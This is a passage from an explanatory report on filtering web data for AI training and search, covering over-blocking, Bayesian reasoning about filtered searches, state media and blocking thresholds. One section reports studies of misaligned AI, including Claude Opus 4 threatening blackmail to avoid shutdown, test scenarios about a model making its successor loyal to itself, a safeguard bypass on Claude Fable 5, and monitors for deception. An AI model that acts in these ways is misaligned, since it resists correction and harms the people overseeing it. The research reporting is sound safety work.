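Evidence is mixed on whether filtering harms general ability. Li and colleagues found that adding a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. But they added it on top of the C4 text, so those models also trained on more text overall. They cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that filtering toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. The biology filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested, however, barely affected general scores.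 Perhaps toxic language appears in many kinds of writing, so removing it reduces variety more than removing one technical subject does.

None of this justifies blocking the harmless pages. Li and colleagues added text that really was toxic, and their experiment doesn't measure what a model loses when a filter discards a page about contraception.

### How to measure over-blocking

The first step in finding what a filter blocks by mistake is to record everything it blocks, including a copy of each page, the reason and the query that led to it. Outsiders usually can't do this. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now seldom release their filtering code or results. The people who wrote the blocked pages usually can't do it either. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a filter for sexually explicit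 images on social media and noted that creators could neither learn what triggered a removal nor contest it.

The developer then draws a random sample of the blocked pages. Stark criticised rival studies for skipping this step. One had tested filters on the results of a Google search for "free adult sex", which would contain few of the clean pages that a filter might wrongly block. A simple random sample contains too few pages from small groups for a precise estimate. If 300 of 400 sampled pages are harmless, the true share is probably within about 4 points of 75 per cent. But if only ten of the 400 are in Swahili and eight of those are harmless, the true share for Swahili could be from about 50 to 95 per cent. The developer should therefore sample each language and subject separately, then weight the results to get an overall figure.

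Experts have to label the pages, because a layperson may not be able to tell a routine virology method from a dangerous one. Mendu and colleagues offer a reasonable model. Two specialists independently labelled each of 491 pages, then discussed their disagreements and clarified the guidelines. Their three labels (safe, topical and toxic) also make it possible to check whether a filter blocks pages for their subject rather than their purpose. It would help to hide the filter's score from the experts so that it can't influence them.

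Precision measured on such a set won't hold on the web, because the share of toxic pages is different. At most about a third of those 491 pages were toxic, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of the web collections, and the arithmetic at the start of this section shows how much that share affects precision. A developer needs a random sample of ordinary pages to estimate the false-positive rate in use.

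The developer should report both the share of blocked pages that were harmless and the share of harmless pages that the filter blocked. In the illustrative example, the first is 95.5 per cent and the second 2 per cent, so either figure alone would be misleading. The developer should also break both figures down by subject and language. A filter that blocks 1 per cent of 900,000 harmless English pages and 11 per cent of 100,000 harmless pages in other languages blocks 2 per cent of harmless pages overall. The audits of C4 and Common Crawl by Dodge and colleagues and Stranisci and colleagues covered only English text, so they couldn't have found such a gap between languages.

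Counting wrongly blocked pages doesn't show how much knowledge is missing, because other pages may contain the same information. If a filter blocks one of 50 pages that name the antidote to an insecticide, an assistant can find it on another, but if the filter blocks the only such page in Swahili, someone searching in Swahili may get no answer. To measure the loss, a developer can collect ordinary questions from each field and language, run them with the filter on and off, and have experts mark the answers. Over-blocking does real damage on the questions that the assistant answers correctly only with the filter off.

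## How does a filtered web distort a model's picture of the world?

A filtered web can mislead a model even when every remaining page is accurate. During a search, the model may treat a missing report as a sign that nothing happened. During training, it learns mostly from the writers whose pages get through. Removing more pages often doesn't correct either error. Adding the missing kind of text seems to work better, and telling the model what a filter hides should help it interpret a search that returns no results.

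### What an empty search should tell a model

Suppose a user asks whether a chemical plant leaked last year. Before searching, the model has no evidence either way, so it gives the leak a probability of 0.5. If the plant leaked, a search will find a report 90 per cent of the time. If it didn't, a search will find one 10 per cent of the time, because some sites publish rumours. This time the search finds no report.

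Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(leak, given no report) = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

The model can reasonably answer that a leak is unlikely. Now suppose a filter hides 80 per cent of all reports, whether true or false. If the plant leaked, the search finds a report only 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.2) and finds nothing the other 82 per cent. If it didn't leak, the search finds nothing 98 per cent of the time. The formula then gives

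P(leak, given no report) = (0.5 × 0.82) ÷ (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.46

The empty search is now almost no evidence that the plant didn't leak, so the model's estimate of the chance that it did should stay close to 50 per cent. A model without information about the filter will still arrive at 10 per cent. Over 1,000 such questions, half of them about plants that leaked, the search will find nothing 900 times. The model's estimates will imply that about 90 of those 900 plants leaked, when 410 did.

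Searching again can make the model's estimate worse. If the filter hides the same pages every time, a second and third search add almost no information, so the estimate should stay at about 46 per cent. A model that counts each empty search as new evidence will instead lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

The error is largest for events that few sites cover. If the filter hid each report independently, a leak reported only by the local newspaper would disappear 80 per cent of the time, while one reported by ten sites would disappear completely only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

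A report that the model does find still raises the probability to 90 per cent, because this filter hides true and false reports equally often. A filter that hid a larger share of true reports than of false ones would weaken that evidence too.

Language models don't work through this formula when they answer, so the figures show what a sensible answer would be, not how any particular model behaves.

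### How publishers' refusals tilt what remains

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources. Among sites with such a file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites.

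The gap between reputable and misinformation sites widened quickly. In archived copies from September 2023, 23 per cent of the reputable sites and 4.6 per cent of the misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. By May 2025, the figures were nearly 60 per cent and 9.2 per cent. Many of the refusals affect search as well as training. In the last set of copies, about 45 per cent of the reputable sites refused ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT.

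Suppose the web had 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites. If half of the reputable sites and 5 per cent of the misinformation sites blocked a crawler, which is roughly the pattern for OpenAI's GPTBot, 450 reputable sites and 95 misinformation sites would remain. Blocking alone would raise the misinformation share from 10 to about 17 per cent.

The same refusals would affect the question about the chemical plant. Suppose true reports of a leak appear only on reputable sites and false ones only on misinformation sites. The model should then put the probability of a leak at 83 per cent instead of 90 if it finds a report, and at 38 per cent instead of 10 if it finds none.

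The robots.txt files probably exaggerate the tilt, because some sites block crawlers without mentioning them there. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. When they used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites refused the request. For Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent. Developers can also license articles that newspapers withhold from crawlers. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so their figures don't establish which sites are missing from it.

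An audit of collected web text suggests that some sources are missing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text made for pretraining. They defined state media as outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences, and separated those whose governments control what they publish from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English text, controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025.

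Most of that rise came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers blocking crawlers. This fits the timing of the robots.txt refusals, but they infer it from page counts.

The 93 per cent figure depends on applying 2025 labels to every year, and those labels class the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent, which is still a large change. State media of both kinds also made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, so most of what a model reads in English comes from other sources.

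In some smaller languages, state media are a much bigger part of the web. They supply 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian ones, and in both languages nearly 60 per cent of that share comes from controlled outlets. They also supply 6.8 per cent of Māori pages, but all of those come from independent outlets. A developer who removed state media from every language would lose a good deal of sound Māori text.

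### What assistants do with propaganda

How often a propaganda site allows crawlers doesn't determine how often an assistant repeats its claims. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28 per cent of answers from 11 leading models contained false information. NewsGuard had asked the models about claims it knew to be false. If one ordinary question in 200 involved such a claim, the same failure rate would put false information in only 0.14 per cent of answers. A false answer may also come from the model's weights, even when no propaganda site appears in the search results.

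Studies of this kind can reach very different figures without contradicting one another. A tester who asks about obscure false claims will find more propaganda than one who samples ordinary questions, because few reputable sites have written about those claims. Counting links to propaganda sites also gives a different result from counting false statements, since an assistant may link to a site to dispute it.

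Li and colleagues tested what happens when state media do reach a model's context. They gave four models, including GPT-4o, state-media articles and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The articles lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons, raised it in 2 and left it about the same in 6. Supplying Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in 7 of 8 comparisons, which is unsurprising because the answers were scored against Wikipedia.

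A more useful comparison varied the outlets the models could draw on. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian ones. In the other, every question retrieved articles from all the countries that claim the disputed territory. The pooled articles made all four models more consistent across languages and reduced their bias towards the claimant whose language the user wrote in. But agreement with Wikipedia was lowest with the pooled articles, so including every claimant's outlets didn't bring the models closer to a neutral account.

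This is an argument against filters that remove one government's outlets and leave its rival's. Such a filter would put the model closer to the first version of the experiment, in which it reads only one side. The models tested were already old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better.

### What censorship leaves in the training text

Government censors remove criticism from the web before any developer's filter acts on it, and the same governments often publish their own version widely and for free. A model trained on the result sees less of the criticism and more of the government's version.

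In 2021, Yang and Roberts compared language models trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia from the Chinese company Baidu, with models trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The two researchers also worked on a much larger recent study of the kind of text used to train today's models.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training collection, for long passages shared with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or with articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, some 41 times the number that CulturaX takes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the leader or institution.

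Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked all those sites would still train on the other 88 per cent, because people had copied the text to other sites. To catch those copies, a filter would have to compare the text itself. It would then also remove pages that quote an official statement to criticise it.

To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained three versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled papers covering similar subjects and dates, and the third on general Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made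 answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

The comparison with unscripted news is the strongest part of this experiment because it shows that the effect doesn't come merely from training on Chinese news. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, where the scripted text is scattered through a vast amount of other training data.

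For commercial models, the evidence is less direct. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions, the result was about even. The researchers also studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable models' answers about its government tended to be in its language compared with English. The researchers have since found both patterns again in newer models.

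Other causes could contribute to these differences. People writing in Chinese may view China more favourably even without instructions from the state, and developers may train a model to answer political questions differently in different languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers, which makes these influences hard to separate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes restrictions that a government imposes on companies from biases that a model absorbs from its data. A developer could lift the restrictions by changing how the model responds to certain questions, but the biases would be harder to find and remove.

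Some developers filter web text that a government has already censored. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained to represent languages more equally. Its developers removed some Russian-language text by source and by topic. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the remaining Russian text on those subjects disproportionately reflects the state's position. Removing some of that text reduces the position's influence on the model. But filtering can't recover what people in Russia would have written if the law had allowed it, and it probably leaves the model knowing less about what the state tells them. Including independent Russian writing from outside the country would do more to supply the missing views.

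### Does reading about bad AI make a model behave badly?

Training text also describes AI, in novels, news reports and research papers about how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from this text how AI systems are expected to behave. When a developer later asks the model to act as an AI assistant, it may act like the AI systems described in the text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights. The first was based on the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative descriptions of intelligent non-humans, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, which seems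 far more than the share of the web that concerns AI, so it probably also removed many unrelated documents. They repeated some of the remaining text to replace what was removed.

The third and fourth versions kept all the ordinary text and added documents written by language models. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text and included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The documents showed AI systems choosing harmful actions in the third version, and acting safely when faced with the same kinds of choice in the fourth.

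The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between a safe and a harmful action. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had based the new documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to check whether any effect carried over to unfamiliar situations.

| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios used for the documents (%) | Harmful choices, held-back scenarios (%) |
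|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

Removing discussion of AI reduced harmful choices in both sets of scenarios, which is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects how it answers as an AI. The blocklist also removed neutral discussion, so this result doesn't show that frightening stories caused the harmful choices.

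The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Adding them raised harmful choices by 6 percentage points on the scenarios they were based on and made no difference on the held-back ones. A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so even a rate of 51 per cent doesn't show a bias towards harm.

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and they worked about as well without the filter as with it. Part of the reason may be that many of these documents describe an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it rejects it. The model trained with only the filter had hardly any examples of AI systems in such situations to learn from.

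The benefit largely survived post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. After post-training, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to suppress in later training, much as steering worked better on a model trained on text from 4chan.

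A developer can use this method without retraining a model from scratch. When the good examples were added only in the last 1 per cent of training, the finished assistant chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they ran through the whole of training. The method lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points, while filtering lowered it by about 1 point.

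Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak for a more realistic test. The researchers also trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, though it is unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 9 per cent.

### Anthropic's account of the blackmail tests

Anthropic has offered the best-known real example of a model that may have learned misbehaviour from reading about it. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read that a fictional executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. In a post on X in May 2026, the company blamed online portrayals of evil AI for this behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

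Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave a more careful explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether the company's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Most of that training had consisted of chats, whereas the blackmail tests let Claude use tools to act on its own. In a situation its safety training hadn't covered, Claude seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. The researchers think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

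The researchers have some evidence for this explanation. In a related test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a generic AI from a story. They also trained a model on stories about AI systems acting well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. This training reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

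The second result shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that other stories caused the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained without science fiction would still resort to blackmail. Tice and colleagues came closer to that test, though with a much weaker model and a blunter filter.

Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* objected that Anthropic was blaming the internet instead of taking responsibility for its model. The objection is a fair response to the post on X, which said only that post-training hadn't made the behaviour worse or better. The researchers' account accepts responsibility, because it points to a gap in safety training, which is the developer's job to close.

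Their other experiments suggest that good examples need to explain the assistant's values and reasoning. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined an opportunity to misbehave reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included such explanations, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. A filter can't supply these explanations, because it only removes text.

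### What a model loses when developers remove the bad news

A model that has never read about real AI incidents is a poor source on them. If a developer removed reports of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face from both the training text and the search results, the model might falsely reassure a hospital manager who asked whether AI agents had ever attacked an outside company. This would be the same mistake as in the chemical plant example, but on a subject where the developer has an interest in the answer.

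The loss could also affect safety work. Developers use models to monitor other models for deception and escape attempts, and a monitor trained without text about such behaviour might be slower to recognise it. Tice and colleagues didn't measure this kind of loss. Their seven general tests cover subjects such as mathematics, following instructions and everyday facts, so the small drop in the filtered model's average score doesn't show how much knowledge of AI it lost.

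They still think narrow filters are useful in some cases. Detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, for example, could help the model detect when it is being monitored, and few users would miss them. For most other material, they suggest adding good examples and putting existing accounts of misbehaviour in context. A report on the Hugging Face break-in could stay in the training text with an explanation of where the agents should have stopped, so the model would learn what happened without having only the bad example to learn from.

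This advice doesn't apply to every kind of filtered material. Tice and colleagues were trying to influence how a model behaves, and good examples can counteract bad ones. But documents about laboratory safety won't deter someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent, so adding good text can't replace a filter on hazardous facts.

### What changes if the model knows about the filter

In the chemical plant example, the model went wrong because it didn't know that its web search was filtered. The table shows what it should conclude from an empty search if the developer tells it more about the filter. The filter hides 80 per cent of reports in every row.

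| What the developer tells the model | Probability of a leak after finding nothing (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| There is an even chance that a filter hides 80 per cent of reports | 33 |
| A filter hides 80 per cent of reports | 46 |
| The filter withheld a report of a leak from this search | 90 |
| The filter withheld nothing from this search | 10 |

Even a vague warning helps, because it raises the model's estimate from 10 to 33 per cent. A notice about the individual search helps much more. If the search tool discloses that it withheld a matching page, that shows somebody reported a leak, which is nearly as informative as finding the page. If the tool discloses that it withheld nothing, the empty search is reliable again.

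The notice could also give a reason. If the reason were "publisher refuses access", the assistant could name the newspaper, since the user might be able to open the page. If it were "hazardous content", the assistant should not help the user look further. If the filter had removed the page because it suspected the site was a scam, the missing page would be much weaker evidence that the plant had leaked.

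Detailed notices about blocked pages carry risks. An attacker who sees that a hazardous page exists learns that it is worth looking for, and could use a series of queries to work out roughly what a blocklist contains. A notice may also give an agent a reason to look for a way around the filter, particularly if its training rewarded doing so. A developer could limit both risks by giving detailed notices only when the reason for blocking is harmless, such as a publisher's refusal, and a general warning otherwise.

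A model could also overreact to learning that a filter hides most reports. An empty search should still lower the probability of a leak slightly, from 50 to 46 per cent, so the model should not conclude that a leak probably happened. An assistant that treated every gap as evidence of a cover-up would be no more reliable than one that ignored the filter. Developers would need to test whether a model uses such notices sensibly by withholding reports and asking it questions whose answers they know.

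Gaps in pretraining are harder to disclose because there is no search during which a tool could issue a notice. A developer could use the instructions that a model receives at the start of each conversation to describe the main gaps. That might help with a broad gap, such as a lack of independent sources in Belarusian, but a developer can't list every missing event.

Users also need to know about the filter, and they may not find out. OpenAI warns that its offline search for business customers may have no separate indicator that it is on. Users might notice that some results are old, and an administrator may have to ask the company to confirm the setting. OpenAI doesn't explain in its guidance whether ChatGPT is told about missing pages. If a user asks for a specific address that isn't in the stored collection, ChatGPT may reply that it can't open it, so the user can see that something is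 missing. But if the user asks whether the plant leaked, the search returns whatever the collection holds, and the local newspaper's report may be missing without the user or the model knowing.

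## How should a developer decide how much to filter?

A developer should block a page when it expects the harm prevented to outweigh the value lost. A short formula turns this rule into a threshold, but the threshold depends heavily on how much harm blocking prevents, which developers rarely know. Most arguments about filtering are about that number. A developer that can't estimate the harm prevented can still choose something between blocking the page and opening it to everyone, such as giving access only to vetted users.

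### The threshold rule

Let p be the chance that a particular use of a page will serve harm, H the harm that blocking prevents if it does, and B the value lost if the use is benign. Blocking prevents an expected harm of pH and costs an expected (1 − p)B, so it is worthwhile when

p > B ÷ (H + B)

With H = 100 and B = 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 uses of a page would be harmful. Blocking the page prevents 2,000 units of harm and loses 980 units of value, so the developer should block it. But if the material is so easy to find that 95 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, H falls to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17 per cent. Blocking the page then prevents only 100 units of harm but still loses 980 units of value.

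These numbers are only illustrative. H is rarely known, and people disagree about how to compare a stolen password with an unanswered medical question.

The rule predates AI search. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula for classifiers in general and credits it to Elkan. The threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. *The threshold model revisited* describes a version for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

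A developer can also use the formula in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example in which treating everyone with at least a 5 per cent risk of disease implies that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Similarly, a developer that blocks at a 1 per cent risk of harmful use is treating a harmful use as 99 times worse than a lost benign one. The developer may find that ratio easier to judge than H itself.

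A developer can't simply use a classifier's score as p. *To do or not to do* (2021) cautions that a threshold like this needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the cases given a 17 per cent chance, about 17 per cent turn out positive. Many classifiers' scores only rank pages from less to more suspicious. Experts can help calibrate a score for hazardous content by labelling pages, but p also depends on the reader. If a page contains dangerous chemistry but only one reader in 1,000 means harm, p is 0.1 per cent, and blocking is worthwhile only if H is more than 999 times B.

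### Is it pointless to block what is already public?

People who oppose a filter often argue that the material is already public. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can influence AI search, similarly justifies publishing its results on the grounds that manipulators can already buy the know-how, while defenders need measurements to decide what to fix. But it leaves out its templates for generating content, because ready-made tools would make manipulation easier even if the general method is already known.

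Anthropic made a similar argument in the summer of 2026, after outside researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The company said many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, in a statement quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, but it still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour.

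Public availability lowers both H and B. If a nurse can find the same antidote on another page within a minute, she loses little when a filter blocks the first page. The table shows the effect of lowering both values.

| Situation | H | B | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material is hard to find elsewhere | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 95% of the harm would happen anyway | 5 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 95% of the benefit would survive too | 5 | 0.05 | 1.0% |

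The argument from availability therefore supports looser filtering only if blocking hinders honest users more than attackers. This is often plausible, since a nurse with a patient in front of her can't spend days searching the way someone planning an attack might.

The main reply is that AI can find and combine public material faster than a person could. For example, some software for biological design is available only to approved users. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses how AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of this software from public material. They may also reduce the expertise needed to choose and operate such tools. Anthropic gave a related reason for Fable's safeguards, warning that models of this class could help attackers in ways that search engines couldn't.

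If this reply is right, it also weakens the case for filtering page by page. When the danger comes from combining 20 ordinary papers, each may fall well below the threshold, so a page filter would pass them all. A check on the request or the finished answer is more likely to catch the combination.

### How much did AI help novices in a laboratory?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI adds to an ordinary web search. Their randomised trial, held between June and August 2025, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and safety training, but no protocols.

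One group of 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group, of 77, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, although chance could explain the difference (P = 0.059). A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

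The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI added nothing, but reasonable evidence that these models didn't give typical novices an enormous advantage.

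A developer can put these results into the threshold rule, but only roughly. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, about 70 per cent of the successes would have happened without it. An H of 100 would fall to about 30, and the threshold would rise from 1 to about 3 per cent. At the top of the plausible range, H would be about 62 and the threshold 1.6 per cent. At the bottom, AI makes success less likely, so there is no harm to prevent. These estimates treat success at a laboratory task as harm, although the two are different. The trial also tested a model's help as a whole rather than the effect of any particular page. Both groups could search the web, so the trial doesn't show what removing pages would do.

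The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. By June 2026, Anthropic believed its newer Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some restrictions lifted for approved users.

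Anthropic's evidence included an exercise in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model added significant help, and outside experts also graded the results. But only ten people took part, they wrote plans instead of working in a laboratory, and the model's developer ran the exercise. The exercise used a much more capable model than the trial did, but it was a much weaker experiment. Neither gives a dependable value of H for novices using current models.

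### What defenders and researchers lose

Security staff and biologists often need the same material as attackers, so blocking it has a high cost. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, try to take account of this by rating each request in five ways:

- how much of an attack the response would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
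- how much technical skill the response supplies
- how much the response could help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such a request

These ratings match the threshold rule fairly closely. The first three help estimate H, since a response that needs little skill may add nothing beyond what an internet search provides. Help for defenders contributes to B, and a request that legitimate users rarely make may have a higher p. The framework ignores the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. In one test, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

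Linder and colleagues leave the final threshold to each organisation. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle cybersecurity requests, similarly offers five sensitivity levels. At the strictest level, a model should refuse every request for a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a security flaw, and at the loosest it should agree to all of them.

*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of models that help people find information, has a much less flexible dual-use criterion. An answer fails if it would bring a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal, however useful it might be to others. That may be reasonable as one criterion in a test, but a developer who used it as a filtering rule would in effect be setting B to zero, and would have to block anything with the slightest chance of helping someone do harm.

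Fable 5 shows how much users can lose when a developer blocks broadly. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" went to the older model, though it later worked normally. Anthropic said its safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about biology, so it is a poor measure of the effect on biologists, who could be losing the newer model for most of their work.

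Adding a second filter can block more benign requests without preventing more harm. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested this with biology requests. Claude Opus's existing safeguards stopped all 47 dual-use requests, so an extra filter could not catch any more. Judging from the paper's figures, the safeguards also stopped about 45 per cent of the matching benign requests. Adding a keyword filter left the gap between the two rates unchanged, and adding a moderation model narrowed it by 4.3 percentage points because it stopped more benign requests. With Google's Gemini, whose own safeguards didn't distinguish between the two groups, the extra filters created gaps of only 6.4 and 2.1 points.

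A developer should therefore calculate H for each filter after accounting for the other filters. The page filter that Zhan and colleagues tested barely reduced harmful answers to harmful requests, so its H would be low in that setting even if the harm were serious.

### Can a tiny chance of catastrophe justify broad blocking?

Supporters of broad blocking argue that even a very small risk justifies blocking if the harm would be catastrophic. With H at 1,000,000 and B at 1, the threshold is about one in a million. The argument is strongest for a few narrow subjects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, because a pandemic would be irreversible and a developer can later restore any page it blocked by mistake.

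No one can measure p that precisely. A developer would need to follow many millions of uses to show that a page's risk was below one in a million, and it seldom learns what readers do with the page. If it blocked every page it couldn't clear, it might block most of biology, including vaccine research. Treating B as 1 is also misleading when a benign use might save as many lives as a harmful one could take. If both outcomes were equally likely, the expected gain and loss would cancel out.

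Even a catastrophic harm counts towards H only if blocking would prevent it. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biology capabilities, for example by stealing the model's weights. A filter would do little against that attacker, though it could still stop an amateur with no other route.

Experts disagree about how likely such amateurs are to succeed. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes much debate about how seriously to take the threat, especially from people acting alone. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, note that many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose hazardous findings.

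A developer can sometimes decide whether to block without settling how large H is. If it estimates p at 5 per cent and sets B at 1, it should block whenever H is above 19, meaning the harm prevented is more than 19 times the value lost. People who disagree about whether H is 100 or 10,000 can still agree to block. The hard cases are those where reasonable estimates of H fall on both sides of the threshold.

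### Options between open and closed

A developer can filter differently for different users and at different stages of a model's training and use. Several options short of a complete block can preserve some of the value that a complete block would lose.

| Option | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access for verified users | Dual-use material that professionals need | Excludes honest people without credentials |
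| Different rules for training and deployment | Facts that would otherwise remain in the weights | Search can supply the missing facts later |
| Warnings instead of removal | Unreliable or disputed pages | Won't stop someone who intends harm |
| Logged exceptions | Borderline requests from identifiable users | Reduces privacy and may catch misuse too late |
| Appeals | Harmless pages blocked by mistake | Too slow for urgent questions |

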